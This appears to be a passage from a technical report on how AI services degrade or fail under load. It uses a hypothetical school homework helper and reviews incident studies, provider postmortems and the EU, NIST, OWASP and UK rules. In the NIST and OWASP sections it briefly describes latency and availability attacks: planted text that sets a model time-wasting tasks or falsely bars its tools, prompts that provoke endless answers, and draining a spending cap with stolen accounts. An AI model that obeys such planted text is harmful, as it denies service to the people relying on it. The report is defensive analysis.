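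Under Anthropic's policy, customers can still choose a weaker model themselves. *Claude Code Now Falls Back to a Backup Model*, by JessYT, describes a setting added in June 2026 that lets users name up to three backup models to try when their usual one is overloaded. Subscribers who reach their limit on Anthropic's Fable models can pay for more use or switch to another model.

People who use Microsoft's Copilot Chat without the additional licence have "standard access", and Microsoft warns that the quality and performance of some features may vary through the day. It promises a notice when the service is unavailable, but mentions none for lower quality. Directions on Microsoft (2026) observes that the company has now documented this throttling without giving any figures. According to Office Watch, Copilot may also switch these users to a lesser model without telling them. IsDown's *Users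 may have received no response when prompting Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2026) records an incident in which heavy traffic overwhelmed the systems behind one model and the service refused requests, showing users a message asking them to try again later.

OpenAI rations capacity by switching users to another model when they reach a usage limit, even when its servers are not overloaded. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. ChatGPT shows when the allowance resets, if available. In September 2026, however, OpenAI ended the automatic switch to a smaller model in voice conversations for Plus and Pro subscribers.

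Users may not learn that a provider has switched models, even when the provider chooses to disclose it. Anthropic intends its safety-related switches from Fable to Opus models to be visible. But in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, an employee of Cursor, which makes a code editor, explained that the editor still showed Fable 5 after such a switch. Users could find out only from their usage or billing records. A homework helper built on another company's model could also leave pupils unaware of a switch unless its operator passes the notice on.

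Klein and colleagues argue that serving more people a reduced version is better than leaving some with long delays or no response. Meza and colleagues rate the harm to users as low when a service drops features and high when it drops requests. Both papers concern shops and social media, where the missing part is a recommendation or a ranking. When the answer itself gets worse, the choice between giving a worse answer and delaying or refusing one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

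Suppose 60 questions per second reach the homework helper, which can answer 50. The main model gets 80% right and the smaller one 72%.

| Policy | Right per second | Wrong per second | Refused per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the surplus | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Smaller model for the surplus | 47.2 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Smaller model for everyone | 43.2 | 16.8 | 0 |

Compared with refusing the surplus, switching everyone to the smaller model gives 3.2 more right answers and 6.8 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. Switching only the surplus gives 7.2 more right answers and 2.8 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile unless the harm is more than 2.6 times the benefit. However, switching only the surplus requires separate machines for the smaller model, and two pupils at neighbouring desks may get answers of different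 quality.

If a notice leads pupils to check what they read, a wrong answer does less harm, which strengthens the case for using the smaller model.

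## Incident records: what has actually brought AI services down

Microsoft's account of the Bing incident explains one overload in detail, but it can't show how common overloads are or how often they are deliberate. To find out, researchers sort large numbers of incident records by cause. They have used engineers' internal tickets, users' complaints and providers' public status pages, and each source omits different failures.

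### Serious incidents at Microsoft

Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 incidents on Microsoft's inference platform between April and June 2025. Microsoft had rated them 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 4. Five engineers sorted the incidents into four groups by cause, and when the team relabelled 31 of them, about 90% of the labels matched. The percentages in the table's last column are shares of each group.

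| Cause | Incidents | Share of all | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts 40%, exhausted resources 29%, crashes 12% |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment templates 26%, bad machines 19% |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing request headers 81%, invalid outputs 19% |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during software releases 33% |

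By these figures, timeouts and exhausted resources in the engine account for about 65 incidents, or 42% of the total. The labels record only how the engine failed, so they can't distinguish a latency attack from a popular new feature or a model that writes longer answers, which would produce the same symptoms.

In one case, bursts of traffic with unusually high sampling parameters overwhelmed the platform. These parameters control how a model generates its answer. Engineers capped the number of waiting tokens, limited the parameters and throttled individual clients. Ranganathan and colleagues don't report whether the traffic was malicious, but the same limits would have helped either way.

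Automated monitors detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. About 96% were confined to a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. In 75 incidents, engineers only watched until the problem passed, while 44 needed an urgent change to code or settings. In April, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and in May a quarter took more than about 49 hours.

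*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period at the same company, from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers grouped high-severity incidents that had a detailed explanation by cause, but company policy kept them from publishing how many there were. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, customers' use of the service 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%.

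About half of these incidents slowed the service or made it partly unavailable, and 35.7% were failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service ran without errors but returned bad output. This group includes safety filter malfunctions (3.8% of all incidents), in which the filter either let harmful content through or blocked harmless requests.

In a larger set that included less severe incidents, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI incidents also took 72% longer on average to bring under control. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors came from older kinds of service. A monitor that counts error codes cannot detect a fluent but useless answer, so users often reported such answers first.

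### What users and status pages report

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when people run open-source models on their own machines. They started with 5,302 reports on the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and kept the 705 that described a confirmed failure.

Crashes made up 61.1% of these failures, incorrect behaviour 33.9% and hangs 2.7%. The most common cause was the software and hardware around the model, at 45.7%, followed by users' own settings at 25.4%. The sample probably covers installation problems better than attacks or overload, because users are likely to ask for help on GitHub when a model won't start but have little reason to when a working service slows down. It is also skewed towards Qwen models, which account for 449 of the 705 reports.

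In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected all the outage and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published on their status pages for eight services up to August 2024. Median resolution times were around an hour, and over 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours. Incidents peaked during the Californian working day. This could reflect heavier use, engineers making changes during those hours, or both, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

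Only 6.15% of the incident reports included a post-mortem, an explanation of the cause published after recovery. During a major ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024, engineers took 2.7 hours to identify the problem and then 10 minutes to apply a fix. OpenAI published its post-mortem a week later.

Outages have become more frequent by at least one measure. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports Ookla's analysis of complaints on Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. Four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. If Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, user growth alone would push more of the later days over the threshold.

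### DeepSeek: an attack during a rush of new users

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025, after the company released its reasoning model R1. On January 27, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. The restriction acted as load shedding, while existing users could still log in.

The claim has outside support. XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, reported floods of hostile traffic against DeepSeek, some from botnets (networks of hijacked devices). But the survey by Zhang and colleagues uses the same launch as an example of overload without an attacker. In early February, DeepSeek also stopped accepting new payments for its programming interface, citing a shortage of server capacity.

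The surge of new users and the attack probably both contributed to the disruption. Without traffic figures from DeepSeek, outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have overwhelmed the service. XLab described floods of traffic, not the specially written prompts that most of the laboratory studies test.

### Anthropic: weeks of worse answers

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three overlapping bugs that lowered the quality of some answers in August and early September while the service stayed up. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but after a routine change to load balancing, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

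The other two bugs affected how the model chose its next token. A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular processor, sometimes made the system drop the most probable token.

The misrouting harmed some users more than others because the router tended to keep sending each user to the same server. Someone who reached a wrong server was therefore likely to return to it. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

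Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Availability records for those weeks would show almost none of the decline.

### OpenAI: a defence that prolonged an outage

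On July 23, 2026, a network failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT and other products for almost seven hours. According to OpenAI (2026), the provider's maintenance system extended routine work to network devices it should not have touched and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and services had initially recovered by 11:16 a.m.

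Then the provider's automated protection against denial-of-service attacks switched on in more regions and dropped traffic, prolonging an outage that had begun with a maintenance error. Engineers had to get the protection lifted for critical systems, and service didn't fully recover until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered the protection. A false alarm is plausible, because a sudden shift of traffic between regions, combined with retries, can look like an attack.

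Another defence, the rate limit on OpenAI's programming tool Codex, failed on June 2. A configuration change made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a component shared by many products, which used up that component's capacity. A system that supports Codex's rate limits then stopped working properly. According to OpenAI, Codex requests were wrongly treated as over the limit and rejected, so the rate limit failed closed. Customers saw the standard code for "too many requests", which pointed to their own usage rather than a fault at OpenAI.

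A harmful change can return after engineers undo it. On July 25, OpenAI engineers removed an incompatible configuration after 51 minutes of errors. Their block on it failed because of a bug in the deployment system, and an automated process reinstalled it. OpenAI records a second disruption of 34 minutes.

Retries made several smaller faults worse, as queueing theory predicts:

- On February 12, a routine deployment made some clusters reject requests. The success rate dropped by about 35% at the peak, and OpenAI reports that retries temporarily added traffic. The service recovered within 20 minutes, when the deployment finished.
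- A cloud provider took one copy of a database offline for scheduled maintenance. The load moved to the remaining copies, and unexpected retries between OpenAI's own services multiplied it.
- A brief fault behind the login system exposed a lack of spare capacity. Retries, caching and routing then amplified the overload and, in OpenAI's account, kept the system from recovering gracefully.

Other outages began with a loss of capacity. On February 10, demand exceeded the capacity of one group of GPT-5.2 servers because OpenAI had not fully restored the group after an earlier reallocation. Engineers used load shedding to recover, and the disruption lasted about 105 minutes. On March 4, according to OpenAI, a scheduling system ran a large batch of waiting infrastructure tasks at once, which left too little capacity for about half an hour. On July 14, OpenAI accidentally concentrated web traffic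 on part of its capacity for 40 minutes.

OpenAI blames none of these nine outages on an attack, but they are not a random sample. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* counts 36 incidents on OpenAI's public list for July 2026 alone.

### Three providers down on the same morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on September 3, 2026. Individual outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. Many reports attributed the outages to a Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's status history for that day.

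Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the separate explanations the companies later gave. OpenAI described a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, followed by another period of errors. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to partners that use its computers. Public information neither confirms nor rules out a common cause.

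The outages that day matter to anyone who relies on a second provider as a fallback. Chu and colleagues had found no correlation between outages at different providers in records up to 2024, and concluded that customers could use one service as a backup for another. But a homework helper that switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning would have gained little, although Google's Gemini had no official outage. Because providers rarely disclose which data centres they share, the operator cannot easily tell beforehand which backup is independent.

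### Waymo: when every car asks for help

The fallback can also run out of capacity. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

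Stopping to ask for human help is a cautious choice for a single car, and a small staff can handle the requests when few cars need help at once. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request. They can answer 20 a minute, which is plenty if 10 arrive each minute. If a power cut raises requests to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a car that asks for help has to wait ten minutes for an answer.

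Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, with less need for confirmation. The homework helper has a similar weakness if it passes worrying messages to school staff. Staffing based on an average week would be too low after an event that upset many pupils on the same evening.

### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email service, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, Apple and the US National Security Agency. These were not failures of AI services, but many people online suspected that AI agents were attacking the country's computers.

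The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its outage to two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). The FAA's trouble involved a router in Arkansas. Chase blamed an internal software bug (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*).

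Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the US that week, the highest weekly total in a year. But the 30-day period contained only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

AI may have contributed indirectly. Models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and organisations are installing the fixes faster than before. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outages to this patching. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, saw very little in common between the outages and described them as a decades-old kind of cascading failure. In Microsoft's case, Walker reports that a bug, higher traffic and reduced capacity together overwhelmed servers during recovery, much as in the metastable failures described earlier.

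### How often is an attack the cause?

No published record gives a reliable share. The four studies differ in what they could have found.

| Study | Records | How an attack could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 serious incidents | No category for attacks; an overload would count as a timeout or exhausted resources |
| Chen and colleagues | Number not published | No category for attacks, but the text describes one malicious user |
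| Yu and colleagues | 705 user reports | Only if someone running their own model reported it as a failure |
| Chu and colleagues | About 540 public reports | Only if the provider chose to disclose it |

Engineers recorded other things about the 156 Microsoft incidents and did not check them all for attacks, so these results do not show that there were none. The rule of three would put the attack rate below about 2% only if they had checked every incident and found no attacks.

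The malicious user in the study by Chen and colleagues bypassed a limit on the number of items in a batch. Engineers blocked the user, turned on batch size checks and enforced a maximum. In another incident, a single user's request consumed so many resources that it overloaded the service, though nothing suggests that this user meant harm. Engineers restricted that user's request rate.

Providers have occasionally blamed outages on attackers. Besides DeepSeek, OpenAI attributed intermittent outages in November 2023 to unusual traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic at once. Both statements came from the affected companies themselves. The available evidence shows that attacks sometimes disrupt AI services, but most outages with a published explanation had another cause.

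### Why attacks and slow decline can go unrecorded

An attack exploits a weakness, but an incident form usually has room for only one cause, so it may omit the attack. If someone exploited a missing output limit in the homework helper, for example, an engineer could correctly record "missing limit" and not mention the attacker. In ambiguous cases, Ranganathan and colleagues used the cause that appeared first in the incident summary, while Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent one.

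Companies also have reasons to distort their accounts of an outage. Admitting that an attack worked may encourage others to try it, but blaming an attacker can sound better than admitting to poor planning. Many disclose no cause. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, gathered 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google about their general cloud services, but extracted root causes only from Microsoft's 127.

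Alarm thresholds hide smaller problems. Chen and colleagues show a Microsoft monitor that raises a serious incident when more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. At the homework helper's exam-evening rate of 34 questions per second, almost 4,900 questions could fail in an hour without setting it off. A total outage of a little over two minutes could also fail to trigger it. Answers that arrive late but without an error would not count as failures.

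Averages and middle percentiles also hide the slowest responses. Ranganathan and colleagues publish response times only for the 50th and 75th percentiles. In the GateDrain experiments, the damage to ordinary users appeared at the 99th percentile.

Published availability figures can also understate how long users had trouble. A common formula for a day's availability, which Chu and colleagues describe, is

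(1 − (*T*ₘ + 0.3·*T*ₚ)/1,440) × 100%,

where *T*ₘ is the number of minutes of major outage and *T*ₚ the number of minutes of partial outage. A partial outage that lasts three hours on the evening before an exam counts as 54 minutes. If nothing else goes wrong for 90 days, the helper can report 99.96% availability for the period. In the records up to August 2024, Claude had 3,017 minutes of outage, which this formula reduces to 983.

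In September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over 90 days, which Notebookcheck converts to just under eight hours without service. If OpenAI still counts only part of the time in partial outages as downtime, users could have had trouble for up to 26 hours.

### How the incidents compare with laboratory attacks

Laboratory researchers assume an attacker and measure the damage, whereas incident investigators examine damage that has already happened and look for its cause. Neither method shows how likely a particular service is to be attacked. No published explanation of the incidents described here lists prompts written to produce endless answers as a cause.

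The mechanisms overlap more than the causes do. Retries turned small faults into large overloads, a single request exhausted shared resources, and unusual settings made ordinary-looking traffic take too many resources to serve. Even endless repetition, which LoopLLM provokes on purpose, can occur without an attacker. Yu and colleagues list it among user-reported failures. Work budgets, short queues and load shedding are therefore worth having even if nobody attacks the helper.

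The records also include faults that the attack studies leave out, such as wrong settings, failed rollbacks and broken network routes. At least five of the nine OpenAI outages disrupted login or the systems behind it, and spare copies of the model do not help pupils who cannot log in. The test plan for the homework helper covers failures of the model, the filter and the retrieval step, but not of the login service. The operator should add that test, along with one in which a bad setting returns after engineers have removed it. During a login failure, the helper could still offer the approved textbook pages and the helpline number to anyone who opens the site.

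## What laws and technical standards require

Laws and technical standards can make limits, fallbacks and tests mandatory, but they have done little of this so far for AI tools in schools. The European Union's robustness rules do not apply to these tools until December 2027, and the best-known guidance from the US, the UK and the security industry is voluntary.

### What Article 15 asks for

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems.

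Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because of the word "may", a provider without a spare server or a fallback has not automatically broken the law, although it would have to show that its system is resilient in some other way. Article 15 doesn't define "fail-safe", and some developers use the word for a filter that lets unchecked text through, as in the OpenAI toolkit.

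High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake". A latency attack fits that description badly, because the model may still give a correct answer after twenty minutes. It fits the broader term "performance" better, but a lawyer could then question whether a pupil with a valid account is an unauthorised third party.

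Article 15 does not mention overload. When several hundred pupils log in on the evening before an exam, they are not attacking the system, and the surge is not obviously an error or a fault. A retry storm is more likely to be covered, because it comes from the system's interaction with other programs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires figures only for accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions for use, along with how they measured it. They don't have to publish response times, availability or recovery times, and the law sets no minimum standard for any of these. The accuracy figure may describe only normal operation, because the article doesn't explicitly require a separate figure for each degraded mode. If a tool's main model gets 80% of questions right and the backup it uses when overloaded gets 72%, a school that reads "80%" in the instructions will be misinformed about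 the tool's accuracy on the busiest evenings.

### Which school tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists four educational uses that make a system high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what people have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

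The Act makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The July 2026 amendments did not change the four uses.

A homework helper that explains why ice floats does none of these things. If its operator adds a feature that marks pupils' answers and uses the marks to choose what they study next, the helper probably becomes high-risk. The classification depends on how much a tool influences someone's education, which is a poor guide to how much harm its failure could do. Article 15 would not cover the most dangerous failure discussed so far, in which a pupil writes about hurting herself and gets an unsafe reply or an error page, unless the helper also did something on the list.

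The Act covers any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 15 concerns how a system is designed and developed, so complying with it is mainly the provider's job. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, in its guide *Article 15*, interprets the article as also applying to "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use a system, such as schools.

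### A later start, and older products that may stay exempt

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

If a provider puts a marking tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's introductory text, the date of the first sale counts for every later copy of the same type and model. A school could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15, even though a near-identical rival first sold just after the deadline has to comply. Replacing the underlying model may end the exemption if the change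 is significant enough. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

The EU postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into specifications that engineers can follow, and a provider that meets the standard can presume it has met the law. The July regulation gives missing standards and guidance as reasons for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of the changes, describes the standards, the conformity assessment system and the Commission's guidelines as still in development. The regulation calls on the Commission to have such support ready before the new dates.

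Until then, each provider has to decide what "appropriate" means. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms, and suggests engineering practices that might satisfy them. One sensible suggestion is to run software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to behave the same on every machine. But this won't keep a service running when demand doubles.

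Fraunhofer FOKUS offers a list of yes-or-no checks on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The homework helper's operator could answer yes to the second question after running the full test plan, or after only simulating ten pupils for five minutes.

### NIST's names for attacks on availability

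The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a non-binding taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), to give other standards and guides a common language.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines an attack on availability as deliberate interference that keeps *other* users or processes from getting timely access to a system. A user who slows down only their own answer has not carried out such an attack. The definition therefore supports measuring ordinary users' waiting times in a hostile-load test. It does not cover accidental overloads, which appear from the incident records to be an important cause of outages.

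NIST calls latency attacks "energy-latency attacks" and lists them under predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. Under generative AI, it describes attacks on availability that use planted text. The text might instruct the model to do a long task before it answers, claim that the model is not allowed to use its search tool, or make the model replace letters with lookalikes so that the next program in the chain cannot use the output.

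When users type in an attack themselves, NIST's examples of their goals are misuse, theft of private information and loss of integrity. ThinkTrap's short prompts, which drew out endless answers, meet the general definition of an attack on availability but do not obviously fit any of those examples. NIST also leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Fill and Squeeze involves both the model and its platform, because it uses the model's long answers to exploit the rules of the serving software.

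A school could use NIST's taxonomy of attacks to ask a supplier which kinds it has tested its system against, but the taxonomy sets no limits and has no pass-or-fail criteria. NIST cautions that such tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do.

### OWASP's list of limits

OWASP, an open-source security community, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The last entry in its 2025 list, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, concerns applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled amounts of computation. It covers denial of service and attempts to run up the operator's bill ("denial of wallet") or copy a model by querying it many times.

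The entry recommends 15 measures. Several match the defences described earlier: input size limits, per-user quotas, timeouts, limits on queued actions, and monitoring for unusual use. It also recommends graceful degradation. Other measures, such as watermarks in the model's output, mainly protect against copying.

None of the 15 measures limits the length of an answer, although most attacks on current language models try to make answers longer. A timeout can have the same effect if the server stops working on the answer when the timeout expires. The entry also lacks a measure for returning to normal after an overload. It gives no numbers, so the "reasonable size limits" that inputs should stay within could mean one page or a whole textbook for the helper.

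OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), unbounded consumption has risen from tenth place to sixth, and the entry now focuses on attackers who can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests enough, and has added token-counting controls, spending caps, and "circuit breakers" for agents. These breakers limit loops and the number of further operations that one request can set off, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

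The higher rank is weak evidence that such attacks have become common. Votes by practitioners make up three quarters of the score. The rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. These databases mostly collect security flaws, so they are a poor measure of how often services go down. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone, which OWASP attributes to how much companies spend on defending against it.

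A spending cap limits the operator's bill, but an attacker can cause a denial of service by using it up. Suppose the helper's operator pays for at most 10 million output tokens a day, and ordinary pupils need about 3 million, for 10,000 answers of 300 tokens. If an attacker sends 30 questions an hour from each of 200 stolen accounts, and every answer reaches the maximum of 1,500 tokens, the attack uses 9 million tokens an hour. The cap would then shut out every pupil after little more than an hour. A smaller cap on each account, applied first, would prevent most of this.

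### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government (2025) published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025 to tell companies which baseline security measures they should take. The code is voluntary, but many of its provisions use "shall" to mark what an organisation must do before it can claim to follow the code. Each principle also lists the groups it applies to, such as developers and system operators (AGORA, *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*).

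The code is more specific about recovery than Article 15. According to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), system operators should have disaster recovery plans that account for attacks specific to AI. Developers and operators should both maintain and test plans for incident handling and recovery. They should also ensure that their cloud contracts support these measures, which matters to a homework helper that rents its model. To counter attacks through an API, developers should apply controls such as rate limits on access to the model. The law firm's summary gives no figure for the rate limit or for how long recovery may take.

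A buyer could check the recovery provision by asking when the supplier last rehearsed its plan, what failed and how long the service took to return, which is more useful than asking whether a plan exists.

The UK government submitted its code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for an international standard, and promised to update the code to match the result. In April 2025, ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification with 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions that an organisation can track individually. A full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December. An auditor can use the provisions to find missing controls, but a control that is present may still be too weak to handle the load.

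The ETSI standard is not one of the harmonised standards that the AI Act is waiting for. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no EU directive or regulation as connected with it in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). This suggests that following the standard does not give a provider a legal presumption of meeting Article 15. A school can still make either text binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

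Voluntary codes can also become law. The trade association techUK pointed out in its response to the draft that the UK had already turned voluntary security rules for connected products into law after too few companies followed them.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Whom it binds | Overload and costly inputs | Degraded modes and recovery | What would show compliance | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
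| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not by name | Backup or fail-safe plans, as an option | Test reports, until harmonised standards arrive | The provider's own accuracy figures |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | Latency attacks and planted time-wasting tasks | Design that limits the harm a misled model can do | Nothing, because it sets no requirements | None |
| OWASP, 2025 entry | Nobody | Both, with limits on inputs, requests and time | Graceful degradation, but no recovery measure | Presence of each control | None |
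| UK code, basis of the ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Limits on the rate of access | Recovery plans that the organisation has tested | Records of those tests | No access rate or recovery time |

England also has standards specifically for AI products in education, which the next section covers.

### Should the rules set numbers?

Lawmakers have reasons to specify an outcome without setting numerical limits. Systems differ too much for one limit to suit them all. The object tracker in the TrackShield tests had to finish each frame within 50 milliseconds, while a pupil can wait 20 seconds for an explanation. Limits also become outdated quickly. An output limit of 600 tokens was generous for the translation models described earlier, but it would stop many reasoning models before they reached an answer. The legal article *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under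 the EU AI Act* accordingly proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and criteria for adjusting robustness measures to the risk. In the UK, techUK argued that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations rather than prescriptive requirements.

A numerical target can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a law required 99.9% availability over 90 days, and suppliers used the common formula that counts only 30% of partial-outage time as downtime. A helper could then be partly down for seven hours, all on evenings before exams, and still comply.

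Without numbers, however, a buyer cannot compare how two products handle overload. Suppose two homework helpers each receive 60 questions per second. One can answer 50 and the other only 30, so the first turns away a sixth of its pupils and the second turns away half. Both suppliers can truthfully promise that their product "degrades gracefully under heavy load". The second product is probably cheaper, so a school that has only this promise to go on will tend to buy it.

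Companies that have to follow the rules may want more detail too. In the consultation on the UK code, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, but the government reports that respondents repeatedly asked for more guidance on how to put the code into practice. It responded with a separate implementation guide.

A rule could reconcile the two positions by specifying the test and leaving the required result open. Regulators could require every supplier to run the same trial, for example ten minutes at twice the normal peak load, and to publish the share of users turned away, the p99 response time and the recovery time. Schools could then choose the level of performance they need. Article 15 already takes this approach to accuracy, and it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness as well. Results against attackers would be harder to compare because they depend on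 the attacker's skill, so suppliers would have to describe the attack alongside the published figure.

A fixed minimum makes most sense where the acceptable result does not depend on the system's size or design, such as what a child sees when a safety filter fails. A rule could allow at most one answer in 10,000 to reach a pupil unchecked while the filter is down. By the rule of three, a supplier would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show compliance with 95% confidence. It could run these trials automatically on a copy of the service before release.

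## What schools need from AI tools, and what they are promised

Schools are unusual customers for an AI service. Their pupils all start using it when a lesson begins, usually over one shared internet connection. Some will try to break the tool for fun, and others may confide in it. England's product standards for AI in schools cover harmful content in detail but leave out most of what can go wrong under load.

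### When every lesson starts at once

Suppose schools begin using the homework helper in lessons too, and 6,000 pupils open it at the start of the same period. If each pupil sends a first question within two minutes, the helper receives 6,000/120 = 50 questions per second. If each pupil sends 10 questions over a 6.5-hour school day, the average is 60,000/23,400, or about 2.6 per second, so the start of the lesson is about 20 times as busy as the average.

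Planning from the average could leave the schools with too few copies of the model. One copy handles 10 questions per second, nearly four times the average, but after two minutes of peak demand 4,800 questions would be waiting, and the copy would need another eight minutes to clear them. Even the helper's five copies have no spare capacity, because together they handle exactly 50 questions per second and pupils do not spread their questions evenly. If half the pupils ask within the first 30 seconds, 100 questions per second arrive and a backlog of 1,500 builds up. A retry storm then starts, because the last pupil in that queue would have to wait 30 seconds, but her browser times out after 20 and resends the question.

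Pupils in a class often begin with the same task, so the operator can reduce the initial load with little computing. If the teacher sets the task the day before, the helper can prepare one opening hint, check it, and send it to everyone without running the model again. Pupils then reach their first individual question at different times. If 6,000 questions are spread over ten minutes, they arrive at only 10 per second.

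Probably few schools produce such a surge today. In IFF Research's *Technology in Schools survey* (2025), a government survey of mainstream schools in England, 79% of primary teachers and 69% of secondary teachers said pupils used digital devices in fewer than a quarter of their lessons, if any. About 73% of schools restricted pupils' use of generative AI in lessons. The answers date from early 2025, and use may have grown since. A tool that has coped so far may never have faced a full surge at the start of a lesson.

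### One address for a whole school

School networks commonly send all their internet traffic through one or a few public addresses. A thousand pupils then look like one very busy user to a service that counts requests by address.

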